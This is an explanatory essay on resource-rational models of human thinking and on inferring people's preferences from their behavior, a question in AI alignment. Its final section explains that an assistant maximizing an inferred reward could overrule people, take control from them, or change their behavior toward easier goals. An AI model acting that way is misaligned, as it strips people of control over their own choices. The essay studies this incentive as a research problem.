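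With the resource-rational model, the machine can also learn more from the same behavior. Suppose it sees the person's answers only after the anchor of 100, and the person answers 60 at ordinary stakes and 50 when errors matter four times as much. If the machine assumed a fixed bias, it would have to treat the difference as noise or a change of mind. In the resource-rational model, the higher stakes remove three-quarters of the bias, so the 10-point drop implies that the original bias was 13.3 points and the value is 46.7.

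This calculation fails if anchoring does not respond to the stakes. The person would then say 60 both times, and the machine would conclude that there was no bias and that the item is worth 60 to them. That is a realistic danger, because the large metastudy of given anchors found that paying people for accuracy had little or no effect. (The full model allows for this when people know little about a quantity, but then the machine also has to know how uncertain they are.)

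### Do people anchor on prices?

The published model of anchoring concerns factual estimates, such as the boiling point of water on Everest. In an experiment on prices by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite this experiment in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and point out that a complete account of people's errors would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

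In replications, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only weak effects on prices in 2012, and Maniadis, Tufano and List found an effect in 2014 that was smaller than the original and not statistically significant. A machine should therefore not assume that seeing a number will shift the price someone names a quarter of the way toward that number.

There may also be no fixed value to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If seeing 100 helps someone decide what an item is worth to them, 46.7 describes nothing in their mind. Two unknowns can always fit two reports, so testing the formula requires a third. For example, if the formula is right, the person will name 50 after seeing 60.

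### Inferring a limit when the goal is known

Researchers have built systems that infer other limits, such as attention and memory. Banerjee and colleagues start from value-guided construal, a theory in which people plan with a simplified picture of their situation. A driver includes an object in this picture if considering it improves the drive by enough to justify the attention. To this resource-rational core, Banerjee and colleagues add hand-specified biases, with a weight $\lambda$ for each type of object. Under their formula, the odds that a driver considers an object are

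$$\exp(\text{gain} - 1 + \lambda)$$

where the gain is the number of points the driver saves on average by considering the object, and 1 is the cost of paying attention to it.

If considering a patch of ice saves 5 points, an unbiased driver considers it 98% of the time, and a driver with $\lambda = -10$ almost never does. If the ice is next to a parked car and ignoring it would lose 30 points, both drivers almost always consider the ice. Biases about parked cars were hard to identify because hitting one loses at least 100 points, more than enough to outweigh the simulated drivers' weights of −50 to 50.

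Banerjee and colleagues compared their method with standard inverse reinforcement learning on 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the standard method the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discounting. The best-fitting driver was much more erratic than the original and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver used two icy gaps between traffic cones about equally often, but the fitted one mainly used the first.

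The comparison shows that a few extra rewards cannot always reproduce the effects of limited attention. A separate bonus for every move in every square could reproduce how often the driver made each move, but it would be useless for predicting what the driver would do on another road.

The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo. From 80 drives per driver, about 12 minutes in total, it recovered 215 simulated drivers' biases about how other vehicles were moving relative to their own. In all of these experiments, the machine was given the rewards and used the same model that had generated the behavior. Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on human drivers, and inferring rewards and biases together, to future work.

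Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, apply the same approach to memory. Their simulated user looks at an object in one room and then must walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, each remembered sighting disappears with probability $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.4$, a sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting. Two earlier sightings, which have been through four and five rounds, raise the chance of remembering at least one to 37%, so it can be worth staying in the room to look more than once. With $\theta = 0.7$, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. With $\theta = 1$, looking is pointless, and the user goes straight to one end at random.

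A machine that assumed the user had perfect memory might conclude that a user who goes back likes being in the room. Zhu and colleagues' method estimates $\theta$ from the user's movements. After 100 steps, its average estimate was within 0.01 of the true rate. In one run, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 because the two rates lead to similar actions. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and direct the most forgetful ones to the right end.

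The test was easy, however. The machine was given the reward, the layout and the form of forgetting, and the true rate was always one of its 11 candidate values. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method on real people, and they acknowledge that their model of memory is probably too simple.

### Inferring goals and limits together

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a person in a maze who walks to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is just as good but harder to work out, and the same person walks to the blue star. A Boltzmann model predicts the same choice in both mazes because its predictions depend only on the value of each option. Someone who can look only a few moves ahead would choose the orange star in the first maze and the blue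 star in the second.

Jacob and colleagues represent the limit as a budget $b$, the amount of planning a person does before acting. The machine does not observe the budget, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{action} \mid R) = \sum_b P(b)\, P(\text{action} \mid R, b)$$

The model then searches for the rewards $R$ and the distribution of budgets that best explain the behavior. In mazes with five exits, it predicted 44% of simulated walkers' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered almost exactly how far ahead each walker looked, which ranged from 1 to 20 moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, although the walkers also moved partly at random. If their explanation is right, a model can infer someone's planning limits almost perfectly and still infer the wrong rewards.

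The improvement was small with real people. In a game where one player describes a color so that another can pick it out of three, the model identified the intended color 84.0% of the time with budgets fitted by skill level, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. In chess, Jacob and colleagues took winning as the goal, inferred only the budget, and predicted 44.2% of moves, while the best existing method predicted 43.8%. The inferred budgets were more informative. They were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move, as one would expect if people think longer when they can and when it matters.

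*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred rewards from 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Its method learns a single reward and several ways of pursuing it. Each way adds up the reward in full for a different number of steps ahead and uses a learned estimate for everything later. Another part of the system estimates which number of steps best fits the person's behavior in each situation.

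On episodes left out of training, the method predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes people have unlimited foresight. In the highway task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. But the two methods inferred consistent rewards, so allowing for limited foresight improved predictions of people's actions much more clearly than it changed the account of what they wanted.

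### Does a better human model find better preferences?

Researchers can check inferred preferences only against evidence of people's preferences that they did not use in the inference. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had such evidence for one set of choices in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. In their model, people have a rough sense of how good each option is overall and compare individual features, usually correctly. They choose the option with the highest expected utility given both. De Peuter and colleagues call this "computationally rational", which is close to what resource-rational means here.

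A resource-rational model can explain why adding a bad option sometimes makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose 30% of people choose a trip to London over a trip to Paris when both include free coffee. Adding the same London trip without coffee might raise the share who choose London with coffee to 40%. A Boltzmann model with fixed utilities cannot produce this, because in that model a new option can only reduce the shares of the others. In De Peuter and colleagues' model, the new option provides information, because London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and an option that beats another is more likely to be good. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average option would be worth 50, but the better of two would average 67.

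De Peuter and colleagues tested their model on people's judgments of which of two voting districts was more compact. They inferred how much weight people gave to six geometric features, then used those weights to rank other sets of districts that participants had ranked separately. Their model put 81% of pairs in the same order as the participants did, compared with 58% for a Boltzmann model and 64% for a model that learned from data how the available options change people's weights. This last model was worse than De Peuter and colleagues' at recovering people's preferences, even though it was better at predicting choices left out of the original data.

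This is the most direct evidence that assuming people make good use of limited information can improve reward inference with real people, but it comes from only six sets of rankings. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for a test across the six sets, but a test of that kind cannot give a p-value below about 0.016 with six pairs, so the paper presumably counted repeated fits to the same data as separate evidence. De Peuter and colleagues also had to guide the fit with prior assumptions about plausible noise levels. In addition, the rankings recorded people's judgments of compactness, which are not quite the same as what they want.

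The systems compare as follows:

| System | Limit | Wants | Behavior | How the limit enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Attention | Assumed known | Simulated | Best trade-off, plus hand-specified biases |
| Zhu and colleagues | Memory | Assumed known | Simulated | Best actions for a given rate of forgetting |
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Planning | Inferred | Simulated | Fitted to behavior |
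| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Planning | Assumed known | Real people | Fitted to behavior |
| Kim and colleagues | Foresight | Inferred | Real people | Fitted to behavior |
| De Peuter and colleagues, districts | Precision | Inferred | Real people | Best choice given fitted noise |

None of them both infers what real people want and derives how much they think from the cost of thinking. The main advantage in the price example, predicting how a bias changes with the stakes, therefore remains untested in reward inference. Rawat and Rust describe an approach that comes closer in principle. It assumes people pay attention only when the information is worth the effort, and it infers both their rewards and the cost of information from their choices.

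### Why behavior and simplicity are not enough

All of these systems make assumptions about how people think, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows why they have to. It divides a person into a reward function $R$, which contains their wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all their biases. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

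$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even a machine that already knows $\pi$ still has to split it into $p$ and $R$. As mentioned earlier, any reward can fit, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. In the price example, all of these accounts fit:

- The item is worth 46.7 to the person, and they anchor.
- The person wants to name exactly the prices they name, and makes no mistakes.
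- The person wants nothing, and names prices by a fixed habit.
- The person wants to avoid naming those prices, and always does the opposite of what they want.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every account has to generate the person's behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The last three accounts need only that program and a few extra lines, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so they are among the simplest possible. Simplicity also cannot distinguish the first account from one that reverses both its reward and its planner, because the reversal adds only a few symbols to the program.

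Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than these three. It has to specify the size of each bias in each situation, and people disagree about which choices are mistakes. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, since the three strange accounts can run about as fast as the behavior itself. (This is not a test of resource rationality, which concerns the cost of the person's thinking and not the cost of running the machine's explanation.)

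Choosing between two theories that make identical predictions has no practical effect in science. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about theories that no data could ever distinguish. But the choice matters a great deal for an assistant acting on someone's behalf, because an assistant that adopted the fourth account would try to do the reverse of one that adopted the second. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs assumptions about wants or rationality that observation cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions.

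### Does resource rationality supply the missing premise?

Resource rationality is an assumption of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building it into a machine's prior expectations about how long people think and how complex their picture of a situation is. This rules out the mirror image, because someone who carefully works out the best option and then picks the worst is not using their time well.

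Resource rationality narrows down the errors people are likely to make, but it does not rule out the second account, in which the person wants to name exactly the prices they name. That person gets everything they want with hardly any thought, so by the resource-rational standard they are doing better than someone who anchors. To reject this account, the machine needs a separate assumption about what people are likely to want, namely that seeing the number 100 does not change what the item is worth to the person. The price example relied on this assumption when it used the same value for both reports.

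If someone spends five minutes choosing a pension, the machine also can't tell whether they care a lot about the result but have very little time, or have plenty of time but don't care much. The best point to stop deliberating depends only on the ratio between how much their time is worth and how much an error matters, so doubling both doesn't change it. To separate the two, the machine would have to learn what the person's time is worth from a task with known stakes and assume that it is worth the same when they choose a pension. As discussed for the anchoring and gambling models, there is little evidence so far that limits fitted to one task carry over to a different one.

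Armstrong and Mindermann discuss resource rationality only briefly. They accept that it could in theory explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environment, and so provide priors about how people plan, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. For example, a machine looking for the goal that best explains someone's taste for sugar might settle on storing fat for a famine. The objection is weaker for habits that people learn during their own lives, since their own rewards shape those habits.

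Evidence about how people think could help to infer their goals when their actions alone are not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She might call because she estimates from the cards that she is likely to win, which suggests that she wants money. She might also make the same call because she judges from Bob's behavior that she is likely to lose, which suggests that she wants to flatter him. Resource-rational models describe such calculations, so response times or the information people look up could help to test the models. But researchers would still have to work out what each part of the calculation represents in a real brain, which Armstrong and Mindermann warn is an old and difficult problem.

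### What if people are not resource-rational?

A machine that assumes people make optimal use of their limited cognitive resources has to explain every shortfall by what they want or by the time and effort that doing better would take. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes comparing prices to save a dollar. The machine would infer that they value their time at no more than $3 an hour, or that they enjoy comparing prices. If they misjudged how long it would take, both conclusions are wrong, and an assistant acting on them might give the person more prices to compare.

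One response is to loosen the assumption, as Banerjee and colleagues do with their bias weights. De Peuter and colleagues also tried this by adding learned effects of the available options to their model. The new version predicted choices between districts better than the other models did. But it put only 76% of the separately ranked pairs in the right order, down from 81% before the change, though the difference was not statistically significant. A more flexible model has more ways to explain a choice by something other than what the person wants.

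Another response is to assume less. Ruling out the mirror image requires only that people tend to choose what they think is better, not that they think for exactly the right length of time. Weaker assumptions are also enough for part of the price example. Suppose higher stakes reduce anchoring by some unknown amount, and the person's price falls from 60 to 50 after the high anchor and rises from 40 to 45 after the low one. If people never adjust past their true value, the item is worth between 45 and 50 to them. This inference doesn't depend on the time cost or on whether the person chose the best number of steps. It gives a range instead of a single number, but the range is still correct if people respond to the stakes less than they should.

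### How much computation does inversion take?

To invert a resource-rational model, a machine has to work out how a person would think under each combination of wants and limits it considers. With 100 possible sets of wants and three limits that could each take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations. For each one, the machine may have to solve a planning problem or find the best way to think about it.

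The systems described above make this manageable in different ways. Jacob and colleagues use planning procedures that can stop at any time and give the best answer so far. To work out what someone would do after looking 20 moves ahead, such a procedure first works out what they would do after looking 1, 2 and so on up to 19 moves ahead. The machine can therefore test all 20 budgets with no more computation than the largest one needs. This works when the limit is on how many steps a person takes to improve an answer, as in the anchoring model, but not for every kind of limit.

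Zhu and colleagues computed the best behavior for each of their 11 rates of forgetting in advance. Even then, an exact calculation would have to consider every sequence of places the user might have been and every way the user's memories might have decayed. By their formula, that takes on the order of $10^{16}$ operations for ten places and ten steps. Their approximation, which tracks a limited number of guesses about the user's memory, would take about 110,000 operations with 100 guesses for each rate. But if the machine also had to infer the reward, it would need to compute the best behavior for all 11 rates again for each reward it considered.

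Banerjee and colleagues trained one general driving policy and hid objects from it to imitate a driver who ignores them. With 15 other vehicles on the road, a driver might consider any of 32,768 combinations, but the team tested only the 15 in which the driver considers a single vehicle. De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate their cognitive model, and the networks ranked options in the same order as the original calculation about 92% of the time. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that too few training examples made the networks less accurate for choices between cars. For those choices, the model that learned the effects of the available options predicted best.

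These shortcuts introduce their own errors. If a network imitates the cognitive model badly in some situations, the machine may attribute the difference to the person's preferences. Researchers can check for this by simulating people with known preferences, but this does not test whether the cognitive model describes real people.

### What should an assistant do with the answer?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several reasons to use resource-rational models in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Assuming that people are resource-rational narrows down the errors they are likely to make and allows a machine to infer a goal from a plan that failed. The assumption is also ethically appealing because it treats people as having reasons for what they do while allowing for mistakes. On this view, a person's preferences correspond to how they would act if they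 were more thoughtful and better informed.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, note that recent alignment proposals use resource rationality because people have limited cognitive abilities and may not have rational preferences. They offer a mathematical framework in which an agent chooses what to remember and is penalized for what it remembers, but they leave fitting such models to data for later work.

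Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out a limitation of most resource-rational models, which still represent what people want as a single number to maximize, minus the cost of thinking. Some people may neither prefer one of two very different options nor regard them as equally good. Better assumptions about mental limits would not help a machine represent that.

Separating wants from errors also gives an assistant a reason to overrule people. In the price example, an assistant that trusts its estimate of 46.7 would turn down an offer at 55 that the person would have accepted after seeing 100. Refusing helps if the person anchored, but not if they had decided the item was worth 60. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that maximizes an inferred reward generally gains by taking control from anyone who pursues that reward imperfectly. It may even gain by changing people's behavior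 so that they pursue a goal that is easier to satisfy. Assuming people are resource-rational does not remove this incentive, because a person who makes the best use of a limited mind will still often do worse than a machine with more computing power.
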